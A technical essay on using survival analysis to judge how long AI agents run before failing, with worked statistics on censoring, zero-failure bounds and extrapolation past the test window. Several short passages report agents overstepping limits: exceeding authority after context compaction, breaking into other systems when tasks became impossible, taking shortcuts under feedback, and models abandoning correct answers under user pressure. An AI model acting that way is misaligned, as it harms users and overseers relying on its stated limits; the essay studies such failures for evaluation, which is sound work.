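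Greenwood's formula cannot measure uncertainty when no run has failed. The sum is empty, so the variance is zero and the interval for the developer's 300 clean runs would be from 1 to 1. Fay and colleagues found the same problem in a vaccine experiment on catfish, where all 20 vaccinated fish survived and all 20 controls died. The standard method estimated the difference in survival as 1, with an interval from 1 to 1, even though the experiment had only 40 fish. *KoMbine* (2025) attributes the problem to using observed proportions in place of the unknown true probability. Fay, Brittain and Proschan (2013), in *Pointwise confidence intervals for a survival distribution with small samples*, offer a procedure based on exact probabilities that gives a usable interval even when the estimate is 0 or 1.

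A 95% interval at hour 12 applies only to that hour. When such intervals are drawn along a whole curve, they contain the entire true curve less than 95% of the time. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* reports 1,000 simulations with 200 subjects each, and in 61.2% of them the true curve went outside the plotted limits somewhere. A claim about the shape of the curve, such as that risk jumps at hour 12, needs wider limits called simultaneous confidence bands.

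### Comparing agents and conditions

Regression models relate onset times to characteristics of the run, such as the model, the prompt or the difficulty of the task. Three kinds are common, and they differ in how they assume a characteristic affects onset.

*Discrete-time hazard regression* gives every run one row for each step it survived, plus one for the step at which it failed. With steps of an hour, the ten runs become 145 rows, three of which record a failure. An ordinary logistic regression on these rows then estimates the hazard:

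ln[h(t)/(1 − h(t))] = αₜ + βx.

The terms αₜ let the baseline risk vary freely over time. The term βx shifts the log-odds of failure by the same amount at every step, and exp(β) is the *odds ratio*. If a harsher prompt has an odds ratio of 2, it doubles the odds of failure at both step 1 and step 19, unless the analyst adds terms that let the effect change over time.

*Cox regression* does something similar in continuous time, with h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(βx), but the analyst doesn't need to specify the baseline hazard h₀(t). At each failure, the method computes the probability that this run, out of all those at risk, would be the one to fail. For the failure at hour 2, run i's probability is exp(βxᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(βx) over all ten runs at risk. The baseline hazard cancels out, so only the order of the failures affects the estimate of β. The method assumes *proportional hazards*, meaning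 that one group's hazard is a fixed multiple of the other's throughout. If the ten runs had an easy prompt and a hard one doubled the hazard, survival with the hard prompt would be the square of survival with the easy prompt, or 0.47 at hour 20.

In an *accelerated failure time* model, characteristics stretch or compress the time to onset. The model is ln T = μ + σε, where T is the onset time, μ depends on the characteristics, σ sets the spread, and ε follows a distribution the analyst chooses. If a hard prompt halves onset times, runs with that prompt have the same survival at any hour as the easy runs have at twice that hour. Their survival at hour 10 is therefore 0.686, the same as the easy runs' survival at hour 20. Their survival at hour 20 equals the easy runs' survival at hour 40, which nobody observed, so we have to calculate it from the chosen distribution.

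A Weibull accelerated failure time model with fixed characteristics also has proportional hazards, because changing the scale s by a factor c multiplies the hazard by c^(−k) at every moment.

### Eight models waiting for a larger reward

Bogdanov and colleagues applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator and discrete-time regression to their marshmallow episodes. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek 3.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. They ran each model under 64 combinations of conditions, which varied the persona in the prompt, whether the agent could see its peers' actions, and whether it had to question itself before acting.

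Personas had by far the largest effect. Compared with an adult persona, a child persona multiplied the odds of taking the small reward by 8.65, and a senior persona by 5.60. Obligatory self-questioning raised the odds by 10%, and seeing other agents made almost no difference. When the researchers removed the personas, nearly every agent waited to the end. The failure curve therefore describes models that were given personas, and would be a poor guide to how the same models behave without them.

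The paper reports a failure rate of 17.6%, but its counts of 14,025 failures in 84,540 episodes give 16.6%. The 17.6% is probably an average over the 512 combinations of model and condition, which gives small and large groups equal weight. The paper's separate figures for agents with and without visible peers are labeled "means across cells", and they average to exactly 17.6%. So about 83.4% of episodes were censored, slightly more than the 82.4% in the paper.

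The reported median is a more serious problem. The paper gives a median time to failure of about 17 steps "among the 17.6% who fail". The median over all episodes can't be 17, since more than four-fifths of agents never failed and the curve doesn't approach 0.5. It can't be the median of the failures alone either, because the paper's restricted mean is only 16.47 steps. If each agent that never failed counts as 20 steps, those agents alone contribute 0.8245 × 20 = 16.49, which is already more than the total. If each counts as 19, because the paper numbers the steps from 0 to 19, they contribute 15.67. That leaves about 0.8 for the failures, an average of 4.6 steps each, but a median of 17 would require an average of at least 8.5. The 17 is probably an average of medians across the conditions, with the end of the evaluation window used as the median for any condition where most agents never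 failed. Anyone who read it as a typical failure time would expect most failures near the end of the evaluation, but most came early.

The pooled curve also hides large differences between models. GPT-4o mini accounts for 15 of the failures with a classified rationale, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 4,545. Gemini's risk was concentrated in the first few steps, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and a second rise from step 14 to the end. The regression uses a single set of time terms αₜ for all eight models, so it can raise or lower a model's hazard but can't give one model an early peak and another a late rise. Its odds ratios are best read as averages over the window. Risk was still climbing for Llama and Devstral when the data ended at step 19, so the data don't show how high it would get in a longer job.

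### Nine models under pressure to change an answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied how long a model sticks to a correct answer when a user keeps challenging it. They used 700 questions from 39 subjects and kept only the conversations that began with a correct answer. Up to eight challenges followed, from "Are you sure?" to false claims of expertise. The event was the first inconsistent answer, and a conversation with no inconsistent answer through round 8 was right-censored. The data covered 36,951 turns from nine models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o, a 120-billion-parameter open-weight GPT model, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5, Mistral Large and Qwen 3.

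The main explanatory variable was *drift*, a measure of how much the meaning of the text changes. A large change from one user message to the next was associated with a much higher risk of failure. For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio in the Cox model was about 4.7, and in the accelerated failure time model the expected time to failure fell to roughly 15% of what it would otherwise be. Since the challenges came from eight fixed templates, some of this effect may be due to particular templates rather than drift.

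Tests of the Cox model found that the proportional hazards assumption fails for this message-to-message drift (p = 0.032, or 0.021 in a larger version of the model) and for the terms that let drift affect each AI model differently (p = 0.003). They found no clear violation for total drift or message length. The hazard ratio of 4.7 is therefore an average over eight rounds, during which the true ratio changed.

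Li and colleagues conclude that accelerated failure time models suit the problem better, because their predictions were much more accurate. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability of survival and what happened (1 or 0). Averaged over the rounds, it was about 0.34 for the Cox models and 0.18 for the others. This comparison is doubtful for several reasons:

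- A forecaster who gave every conversation a 50% chance at every round would score 0.25. A Cox score of 0.34 is worse than that, which points to a fault in how the predictions were produced more than to a moderate violation of an assumption.
- The best score came from a Weibull model, which has proportional hazards itself when the characteristics are fixed.
- Two of the models have a Brier score of 0.000 at round 8. That would take perfect foresight, in a test set where the paper counts 88 failures and 52 clean conversations.
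- The test set should be a fifth of all conversations. With at most nine turns each, 36,951 turns make more than 4,100 conversations, so a fifth would be over 800, not 140.

The most surprising finding was that total drift, summed over the conversation, appeared to protect against failure. But this total grows with every round, so longer conversations accumulate more of it. The accelerated failure time models used one summary of drift per conversation. If that summary ran to the end of each conversation, long survival would produce high total drift, not the reverse. The paper also describes the quarter of conversations with the most total drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

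The researchers also built a warning system that estimates the risk of failure within the next two rounds. It raised an alert before the failure in 76% of failing conversations and gave a false alarm in 19% of clean ones, which makes it useful within the eight rounds tested. For the low-risk conversations, however, the paper reports median survival as "7.8+" or "8.0+", meaning that the median was not reached. Eight rounds are too few to show whether those models would give in at the ninth challenge or much later.

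### After the last observation

The Kaplan–Meier curve falls to zero and is complete if the longest-observed run ends in failure. If that run is censored, as at hour 20 in the ten-run example, the curve stops above zero and is undefined after that time.

Efron's equation shows why. After hour 20 no run is known to be clean, so only the censored runs count, each with its estimated chance of having lasted:

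Ŝ(t) = (1/10) · [Ŝ(t)/0.80 + 6 · Ŝ(t)/0.686] = Ŝ(t).

The terms in the bracket add up to 10 · Ŝ(t), so the equation reduces to Ŝ(t) = Ŝ(t), which any value from 0 to 0.686 satisfies. Efron claimed that only one curve meets his condition, but Bačák makes the general point that this is true only up to the last observed time.

Software and formulas that need a complete curve have to fill in the part after the evaluation ends. Efron's convention, described in *Robust Bias Estimation for Kaplan-Meier Survival Estimator with Jackknifing* (2013), recodes the last censored observation as a failure, so the curve drops to zero. The convention that statisticians usually credit to Richard Gill keeps the curve at its last value indefinitely. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) uses a third, which draws a straight line from the start of the curve through its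 last point and down to zero. Here is what each convention does to the same ten runs.

| Convention | Curve after hour 20 | What happens to runs clean at hour 20 | Mean onset time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efron | Zero | All fail at once | 15.8 hours |
| Straight line | Falls steadily to zero at hour 64 | Failures spread evenly over the next 44 hours | 30.7 hours |
| Gill | Stays at 0.686 | None ever fails | Infinite |

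Efron's version gives the lowest mean that the curve allows. Gill's gives survival estimates that are too high on average if late failures occur. *Variance-Adaptive Upper Confidence Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Kaplan–Meier Survival Estimation* (2026) shows that, for a single run, the error equals the probability that the run fails after observation ends but before time t.

Knowledge from outside the data can sometimes rule out a convention. Lotspeich and Garcia (2022), in *Extrapolation before imputation reduces bias when imputing censored covariates*, work with studies of Huntington's disease, in which many participants leave before diagnosis. Doctors know from the gene that these participants will develop the disease. Carrying the curve forward would mean that they never do, so Lotspeich and Garcia fit a falling curve instead. The evaluators of the agent have no comparable fact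 about their six clean runs.

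## What can be concluded when no run failed

The best-fitting estimate of H(10) from the developer's 300 clean runs is zero, and Greenwood's formula gives it a margin of error of zero. We can get a useful upper limit by finding the largest H(10) at which 300 clean runs would not be surprising.

### The rule of three

If runs are independent, the probability that N of them all reach time τ without a failure is S(τ)^N, which equals exp(−N H(τ)). The larger H(τ) is, the smaller this probability. The 95% upper limit is the value of H(τ) at which it has dropped to 5%:

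exp(−N H(τ)) = 0.05, and so H(τ) = ln 20 / N ≈ 3/N.

If none of n independent runs fails within t hours, the cumulative hazard H(t) is at most ln 20 / n with 95% confidence. Since ln 20 is about 3, statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For example, if 300 runs of 10 hours all finish without failing, then with 95% confidence H(10) is at most about 0.01, and S(10), the probability that a run lasts 10 hours without failing, is at least about 0.99.

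The 95% describes the method. If an agent's true H(10) is above 0.01, fewer than 5% of evaluations with 300 runs will have no failures. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this agent's H(10) is below 0.01. Calculating that probability would require a prior belief about H(10).

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 100 is 4.605. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with software that responds to separate requests, called *demands*. After 4,602 demands without a failure, an assessor can claim with 99% confidence that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. This claim requires that the check report a failure exactly when one occurs, and that the tests pick each demand with the same probability as real use does.

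Both conditions also apply to the 300 runs. If the developer's check catches one deletion in four, the upper limit on the share of runs that fail rises from 1% to 4%. If customers give the agent kinds of work that the evaluation left out, the limit doesn't cover that work.

Even when both conditions hold, a 1% limit may be too weak. If customers start a million 10-hour runs, it allows about 10,000 deletions. To show that fewer than one run in a million fails, the developer would need 3 million runs without a failure.

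### Counting hours instead of runs

The developer may prefer to report 3,000 failure-free hours. Dividing 3 by 3,000 gives a limit of 0.001 failures per hour. This is correct as an average over the first 10 hours of a run, and it matches the earlier result, because 10 hours at 0.001 per hour add up to 0.01.

The limit of 0.001 per hour applies to every hour, including the fiftieth, only if the hazard is constant, though a reader will probably assume it always does. If the hazard is constant, H(100) is at most 0.1 and S(100) is at least 0.905.

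Other hazard shapes lead to very different results. For a Weibull hazard with a known k, the limit of 0.01 grows by a factor of 10^k by hour 100. The last column shows how many 10-hour runs without a failure the developer would need for a lower limit of 0.95 on S(100).

| k | Hazard | Upper limit on H(100) | Lower limit on S(100) | Clean runs needed for 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | Falls | 0.04 | 0.96 | About 230 |
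| 1 | Constant | 0.1 | 0.905 | About 580 |
| 2 | Rises | 1 | 0.37 | About 5,800 |
| 3 | Rises faster | 10 | Below 0.0001 | About 58,000 |

Every row uses the same 300 runs. If k is 0.6, the customer can expect at least 96% of four-day runs to be free of failures, but if k is 3, the 300 runs don't rule out nearly all four-day runs failing. The developer can't use the records to choose a row, because the likelihood of the records depends only on H(10). The developer has to assume something to set a limit at hour 100, but a weaker assumption than an exact shape, such as a hazard that never rises, can be enough.

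### When runs fail together

The exponent in S(τ)^N comes from multiplying the probabilities of N separate runs, which is valid only if the runs are independent.

Suppose the agent's software has a counter that overflows at hour 12 and wipes the list of protected files. All 300 runs are clean at hour 10, but all would have failed at hour 12. When all copies share an onset time like this, 300 clean runs amount to one observation that the shared time is longer than 10 hours. The probability of the clean record is then S(10) instead of S(10)^300, where S now describes how onset times vary from one system to another. The 95% upper limit on H(10) rises from 0.01 to 3.

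If all copies of this system share the same onset time, none will fail in its first 10 hours under the same conditions. But the developer has learned nothing about whether they will fail by hour 12, and almost nothing about the next model.

Often only some of the runs share a cause of failure. Suppose the 300 runs came from one trained model doing 30 tasks, 10 times each. The limit then depends on what determines whether a run fails.

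| What decides whether a run fails | Independent observations | 95% upper limit on the share that fail by hour 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance, separately in each run | 300 | 1% of runs |
| The task | 30 | 9.5% of tasks |
| The trained model | 1 | 95% of models |

A clean record can't show which row applies, because runs that fail together and runs that fail independently look the same when none of them fails. The developer should match the kind of repetition to the claim. Repeating one prompt shows how much the model's random choices matter on that task, and rewording it shows whether the phrasing matters. To support a claim about a type of work, the developer needs to test many different tasks of that type. Showing that a training method prevents the failure requires testing several models trained with that method, however many times each one is run.

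When some runs fail, analysts can account for runs that share a task by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks from AI agents in a user's workspace, calculates its intervals from 5,000 random resamples of its 76 source tasks, keeping all the cases from each task together. When no run fails, though, this method gives an interval of zero width, as Greenwood's formula does.

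Shared causes also undermine the common safety argument that a second agent will catch the first one's mistakes. If each agent misses a danger 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 times. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often both fail.

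Even separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) discusses an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Shared failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

Butler and Finelli show how much a failure estimate can depend on assuming that errors are independent. Suppose three versions of a program each give a wrong answer once in a million executions, run once per second, and vote on the result. If their errors are independent, the probability that the system fails in any given hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be as high as about 1 in 100.

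Testing may not reveal the problem. In another of their examples, one version fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour and joint errors occur at 1 in 100,000 per hour. A year of testing would most likely show no joint errors. An analyst who then assumed that the versions fail independently would put the system's failure rate at 3 in 100 million, more than 300 times too low.

### Starting from a belief about the hazard

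A customer usually wants to know the probability that their own run will be clean. Bayesian statistics can supply one, but the analyst must first state a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about the hazard before seeing the data. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for software that has run for t₀ hours without a failure. They assume a constant hazard λ and a gamma prior, which has the density

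p(λ) = bᵃ λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a).

Γ(*a*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The distribution's mean is *a*/*b*, and we can think of the prior as the evidence from *b* imaginary hours in which *a* failures occurred.

To update the prior, we multiply it by the likelihood of t₀ clean hours, which is e^(−λt₀). This gives another gamma distribution, the *posterior*, with b + t₀ in place of b. The probability of lasting t more hours at a given hazard is e^(−λt). Averaging that over the posterior gives

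P(no failure in t more hours) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

Littlewood and Strigini express ignorance about λ by giving every value equal weight, which corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. Setting a and b close to zero is another way to express ignorance, but they point out that it breaks down when there are no failures, because the posterior no longer has a finite total. With their prior, the formula becomes t₀/(t₀ + t), so the chance of going another t₀ hours without a failure is exactly one half, however long t₀ is. This prior also reproduces the rule of three, since 3,000 hours without a failure give a 95% probability that λ is below 0.001 per hour.

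Here is the probability that a 100-hour run is clean under three priors, before and after the 3,000 clean hours.

| Prior belief | a | b | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every hazard has equal weight | 1 | 0 | Undefined | 96.8% |
| About one failure per 100 hours, held firmly | 10 | 1,000 | 38.6% | 78.1% |
| About one failure per 100,000 hours | 1 | 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The evidence doubles the pessimist's figure but barely changes the optimist's, so an optimist who reports 99.9% after the evaluation is reporting a prior belief.

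All three priors assume a constant hazard. They represent uncertainty about how large the hazard is but not about whether it changes over time, so even a very cautious prior on λ does not account for a failure that starts at hour 12.

### The limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini studied software that must almost never fail. Some aircraft systems, for example, are required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at this rate, they note, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years. An assessor who starts by giving equal weight to every hazard rate would need a billion hours without a failure just to conclude that the software has an even chance of running for another billion without one.

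A more informative prior reduces the testing needed, but only because most of the confidence then comes from the prior. Suppose the assessor wants an even chance that the software lasts a million hours, and has time to test it for 1,000. One prior that gives this result after 1,000 hours without a failure has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. It implies a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before any testing, so the test adds only about 4 percentage points. With a = 0.5, the chance before testing has to be 49.9% to reach the same result.

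Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion by calculating how long testers would have to wait for a failure. If a system fails once in a billion 10-hour missions, the average wait for one failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They assumed a constant hazard for simplicity. They explain that testing becomes even harder if the failure probability changes during a mission, because testers have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission.

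They doubted that testers could often afford more than 10 copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system. AI developers can run thousands of agents in parallel, so total run-hours limit them less. But if every copy of a model starts to fail only after the same length of time, thousands of shorter runs won't reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini described a related shift in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* – 20 years on (2011). Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so it had become more important to ask whether the test setup and its checks could be trusted.

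In the same article, they said their earlier work set no fixed limit on how low a failure probability testers can demonstrate, although it was commonly read as ruling out anything below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence. A developer who wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs fail within 10 hours needs about 3,000 independent clean runs, which may well be affordable. The 1993 arguments apply when the acceptable failure rate is far lower than that.

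### Combining clean runs with modest prior evidence

To use a gamma prior, an analyst has to specify a complete distribution, and few people have beliefs that detailed. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the analyst states one or two beliefs they can defend, and then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the worst result.

Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% sure that software fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands. This belief does not justify even the seemingly cautious claim of 1 in 1,000, because the software could always fail in the remaining 1% of cases. If the expert's doubt is x and the bound on the failure probability is y, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is x + y − xy. Here that is about 1 in 100, ten times higher than 1 in 1,000. Tests without failures help a lot, because software that always fails would not have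 passed even one.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start with a different belief, the probability P that the software contains no relevant fault and so will never fail. This is a belief about the whole system, unlike the never-failing fraction, which is a share of runs. They show that the worst prior puts all the remaining probability, 1 − P, on a single failure probability q. After k clean demands, the probability that the next m are also clean is then

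[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(k+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^k].

The clean tests rule out a q close to 1, and a q close to 0 would do little harm, so the worst value is somewhere in between. When m equals k, the minimum is 82.8% for P = 0.5 and 97.4% for P = 0.9.

Suppose we treat each 10-hour run as a demand, and a developer gave the system a 50% chance of being fault-free before testing. After 300 clean runs, the developer could conclude that the next 300 have at least an 82.8% chance of all being clean. The rule of three alone doesn't rule out a 1% failure rate, at which the next 300 runs would have only a 5% chance of all being clean. As the number of future runs, m, grows, the minimum falls back towards P, the prior probability that the system is fault-free.

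This suggests expanding a deployment in stages, so that each prediction covers a period similar to the one already observed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes such a method, confidence bootstrapping. The method limits early risk, and evidence from safe operation improves the predictions for later stages.

An assessor who can't defend a belief in perfection can use a weaker one. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for beliefs about any number of ranges of the failure probability. For example, suppose the developer gives an even chance that the agent fails in at most 1 in 10,000 runs, rather than that it never fails. By their formula, the minimum for the next 300 runs drops only from 82.8% to 80.4%.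 The difference is large over many more runs, because even a very low failure rate eventually produces a failure.

Salako and Muhammad also warn that the worst-case prior for one claim may be optimistic for another, so the analyst has to find a new worst case for each claim. The method is still vulnerable to wrong assumptions about independence.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when test results might be correlated, more tests without a failure can lower confidence in a system. In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands, but suspects that the test results might be correlated. If the system failed once in 100,000 demands and the results were independent, a million tests would almost certainly include a failure. If all million are clean, the assessor must consider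 that they might share a cause, such as easy test cases or a check that misses failures. Beyond some number of clean tests, confidence in the system therefore starts to fall. A few isolated failures would sometimes leave the assessor more confident, because they show that the tests do not all pass or fail together.

If the system might be fault-free, confidence levels off instead of collapsing in this way. With a 70% prior belief that there are no faults and a 10% belief in positive correlation, their formula caps confidence at about 87.5%, however many tests pass.

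The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether the developer can justify believing that the system is fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest using the record of earlier products from the same process, or how well the verification methods have caught faults in the past. A short record gives only weak support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n earlier products succeeded and the assessor began with no opinion, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after 10 successes. Salako and Zhao consider fault-freeness plausible for a simple nuclear protection system, but not for autonomous-vehicle software that relies on machine learning. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could defend the belief more easily for a small permission check that blocks deletions than for the language model behind it.

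These predictions assume that future demands resemble past ones. Another 10-hour run does resemble the 300 in the evaluation, but hours 11 to 100 of the customer's four-day run may not. If the developer makes no assumption about how the hazard changes, the worst case is a fault that never shows before hour 10 and always shows before hour 100. The 300 clean runs are no evidence against such a fault, so the lower limit on S(100) is P itself. A developer who gave the agent a 50% chance of being fault-free before the evaluation can still promise the customer only a 50% chance of a run without failure.

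## Why the data say little about the time after the longest run

More runs of the same length would not show the developer what happens after hour 10. With 300 million clean runs instead of 300, the developer would know S(t), the probability that a run has no failure by hour t, almost exactly for every t up to 10. The developer would still know nothing about hour 11 without an assumption that connects it to the earlier hours.

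### A proof with two agents

Suppose agents A and B have the same hazard until the window ends at time τ, and different hazards afterwards. If τ is 10 hours, both might have a hazard of 0.001 per hour until then. A's hazard then stays the same, while B's jumps to 10 per hour, so nearly every run of B that reaches hour 10 fails within the next hour.

1. Every record ends by τ. It shows either a failure at some time t or a censored run of some length c, and neither t nor c is greater than τ.
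2. A failure at t contributes h(t)S(t) to the likelihood, and a censored run contributes S(c). Because S(t) = exp(−H(t)), and H(t) adds up the hazard only from 0 to t, both contributions depend only on the hazard up to τ.
3. A and B have the same hazard up to τ. Every record therefore has the same likelihood under both, and so does every set of records.

This argument does not depend on the number of runs. Statisticians say the hazard after τ is not *identified*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

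A more sophisticated analysis of the same data still can't distinguish A from B. A statistical test that rejects A in 5% of evaluations when A is the true agent will also reject A in 5% of evaluations when B is. A Bayesian who gives A and B equal probability before the evaluation must still give them equal probability after it.

The proof covers records of onset times. Evaluators may have other evidence about later hours, such as a log showing that the agent's context window was nearly full at hour 10, but to use it they need a theory of how the failure arises.

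### Bounds with and without assumptions

S(t) never rises and can't go below zero, so for any t beyond τ,

0 ≤ S(t) ≤ S(τ).

For any time t after the window ends at τ, S(t) can be as high as S(τ), if no more runs fail, or arbitrarily close to zero, if the remaining runs fail almost immediately. If the window ends at 10 hours and S(10) is 0.99, then S(11) and S(100) could each be anything from 0 to 0.99. Predicting one hour ahead is therefore no safer than predicting 90 hours ahead unless we assume something about how fast the hazard can change.

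A fairly weak assumption concerns the average hazard over the first t hours, which is H(t)/t. Suppose this average never rises. Then H(t)/t is at most H(τ)/τ for any t beyond τ, so H(t) is at most (t/τ)H(τ), and

S(t) ≥ S(τ)^(t/τ).

If the average hazard never falls, the inequality reverses, and S(t) is at most S(τ)^(t/τ). With S(10) = 0.99, both bounds at hour 100 equal 0.99^10, or about 0.904, which is the value under a constant hazard.

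Requiring that the average hazard never rise is a weaker condition than requiring that the hazard itself never rise. The average stays level or falls as long as the current hazard is no higher than the average so far. An agent with many failures in its first hour could therefore have a slowly rising hazard later and still meet the weaker condition.

After a clean evaluation, only the assumption that the average never rises is useful. The 300 clean runs give 95% confidence that S(10) is at least 0.99, so a developer who can defend this assumption can promise the customer an S(100) of at least 0.904. Assuming that the average never falls gives only an upper limit on S(100), which depends on the upper limit on S(10). The clean runs are compatible with an S(10) of 1, so both upper limits are 1.

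A developer who expects some increase can say how much. If the hazard after τ is never more than m times its average inside the window, then

S(t) ≥ S(τ)^(1 + m(t − τ)/τ).

| Assumption | Range of S(100) when S(10) = 0.99 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 to 0.99 |
| The average hazard never falls | 0 to 0.904 |
| The average hazard never rises | 0.904 to 0.99 |
| After hour 10, the hazard is at most twice its earlier average | 0.826 to 0.99 |
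| After hour 10, the hazard is at most 10 times its earlier average | 0.40 to 0.99 |

### Which assumption suits an AI agent

Some causes of failure make the average hazard rise and others make it fall, and an agent that works for four days could encounter both.

Errors can accumulate because the agent builds on its own earlier work. A false belief at hour 3 may lead it to delete the wrong folder at hour 30. Bouke cites studies in which research agents attempted more shortcuts as they went through more rounds of feedback. He also quotes OpenAI's explanation of how its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The causes OpenAI lists include impossible tasks and the models' persistence over long tasks. If an agent turns to forbidden routes only after the permitted ones run out, its hazard rises.

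An agent's failure rate can jump suddenly as its context grows. When the context window fills up, the agent's software often replaces the older text with a summary, a step known as *context compaction*. In an experiment that Bouke describes, agents exceeded their authority in 87% of runs when the summary left out the limits on what they could do. In a related test the rate was 62%, and it dropped to zero when the researchers restored the original limits. This is the delayed hazard described earlier, with t₀ at the first compaction.

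Rare triggers are consistent with a constant hazard if they are equally likely in every hour of work, as when a certain kind of damaged file occasionally turns up. Other triggers depend on how much time has passed. In one incident that Anthropic reported, the system an agent was supposed to attack expired after 24 hours, which made the task impossible, and the agent compromised an unrelated machine. An evaluation shorter than a day would probably not have created those conditions.

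The best argument for a falling hazard is that agents settle into a routine. An agent may do most of its unfamiliar work at the start, when it explores the file system and installs tools, and then repeat steps that have already gone well. But the decline may not last. Researchers who had stopped the marshmallow episodes at step 13 would have seen the early peak in risk for Llama and Devstral pass, and would have missed the second rise. (A hazard can also fall because the most failure-prone runs drop out first, which is a separate problem.)

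When several causes act at once, their hazards add up, and a rising hazard may be too small to notice until the falling ones have shrunk. The developer should therefore defend, for each failure mode, the assumption that the average hazard never rises. For deleting protected files, this assumption looks hard to defend if compaction or password expiry first occurs after hour 10. It becomes easier to defend if the customer restarts the agent every 10 hours. Provided each restart restores the starting conditions, including the state of the files and passwords, 100 hours of work are ten runs in a row, and S(100) is S(10)^10.

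### Reading a flat curve

In the earlier example with ten runs, the Kaplan–Meier curve stays at 0.686 from hour 12 until observation ends at hour 20. This means an estimated 69% of runs would last 20 hours without failing. The data don't show how many of those runs would fail later.

The model behind this conclusion divides runs into two groups. If π is the never-failing fraction, and Sᵤ(t) is the survival function of the runs that would eventually fail, then

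S(t) = π + (1 − π) Sᵤ(t).

Medical statisticians call this a *mixture cure model*, because they use it for treatments that cure some patients. As time passes, Sᵤ(t) drops to zero and S(t) levels off at π. At hour 20, however, the ten runs provide one equation with two unknowns:

0.686 = π + (1 − π) Sᵤ(20).

This holds if π is 0.686 and every run that will ever fail has already failed. It also holds if π is 0.4 and 48% of the runs that will fail have not failed yet, or if π is zero. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, add that even a well-estimated π describes the population and should not be used to classify individuals. Here, it would not show which of the six clean runs were safe.

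The error can be large. *Cure rate estimation with insufficient follow-up* simulates several settings, including one where the true cure rate is 20% and 22% of the uncured patients have still had no event when observation ends at 3,000 days. The survival curve in that setting ends at about 38%, nearly double the true cure rate.

#### Sufficient follow-up

An evaluation has *sufficient follow-up* if the longest possible observation is at least as long as the longest possible onset time among runs that eventually fail. *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2018) restates a theorem by Maller and Zhou that, as the number of runs grows, the final height of the Kaplan–Meier curve approaches π if and only if follow-up is sufficient. Otherwise it approaches S(τ), which is higher than π.

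The condition is circular for our purposes because it requires that no run fails for the first time after τ, and whether any run does is what we are trying to find out.

Analysts often make up for the missing equation by assuming that Sᵤ has a Weibull or log-normal shape. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues note that, with these shapes, only one value of π is consistent with a survival curve known for all time. They add that estimating π reliably from data still requires sufficient follow-up, because late censored cases could belong to either group. When follow-up is too short, the estimate of π depends on the assumed shape.

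In medicine, outside knowledge can make up for some of the missing data, and Mudunkotuwa and colleagues make clinical judgement the first step of their procedure. They give the example of acute myeloid leukaemia, where doctors typically consider patients cured after five years, though late relapses do happen. Evaluators of AI agents lack a comparable record, but they may sometimes have better evidence, such as a mechanism that makes the failure impossible. If a permission system blocks every deletion in certain runs, evaluators can assign those runs to the never-failing fraction without a survival curve.

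### Testing whether the window was long enough

Maller and Zhou proposed the first test of sufficient follow-up that does not assume a particular curve. Its null hypothesis is that the window was too short. If failures are still occurring when observation stops, the last failure among many runs should come just before the end, so a long gap after the last failure suggests that the failures are over.

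The test for a long gap counts the failures in a stretch of the same length that ends with the last failure. If N of the n runs failed in that stretch, the p-value is (1 − N/n)^n, which is close to e^(−N) when n is large. A p-value below 0.05 therefore requires at least three failures in that stretch, whether there were ten runs or ten thousand.

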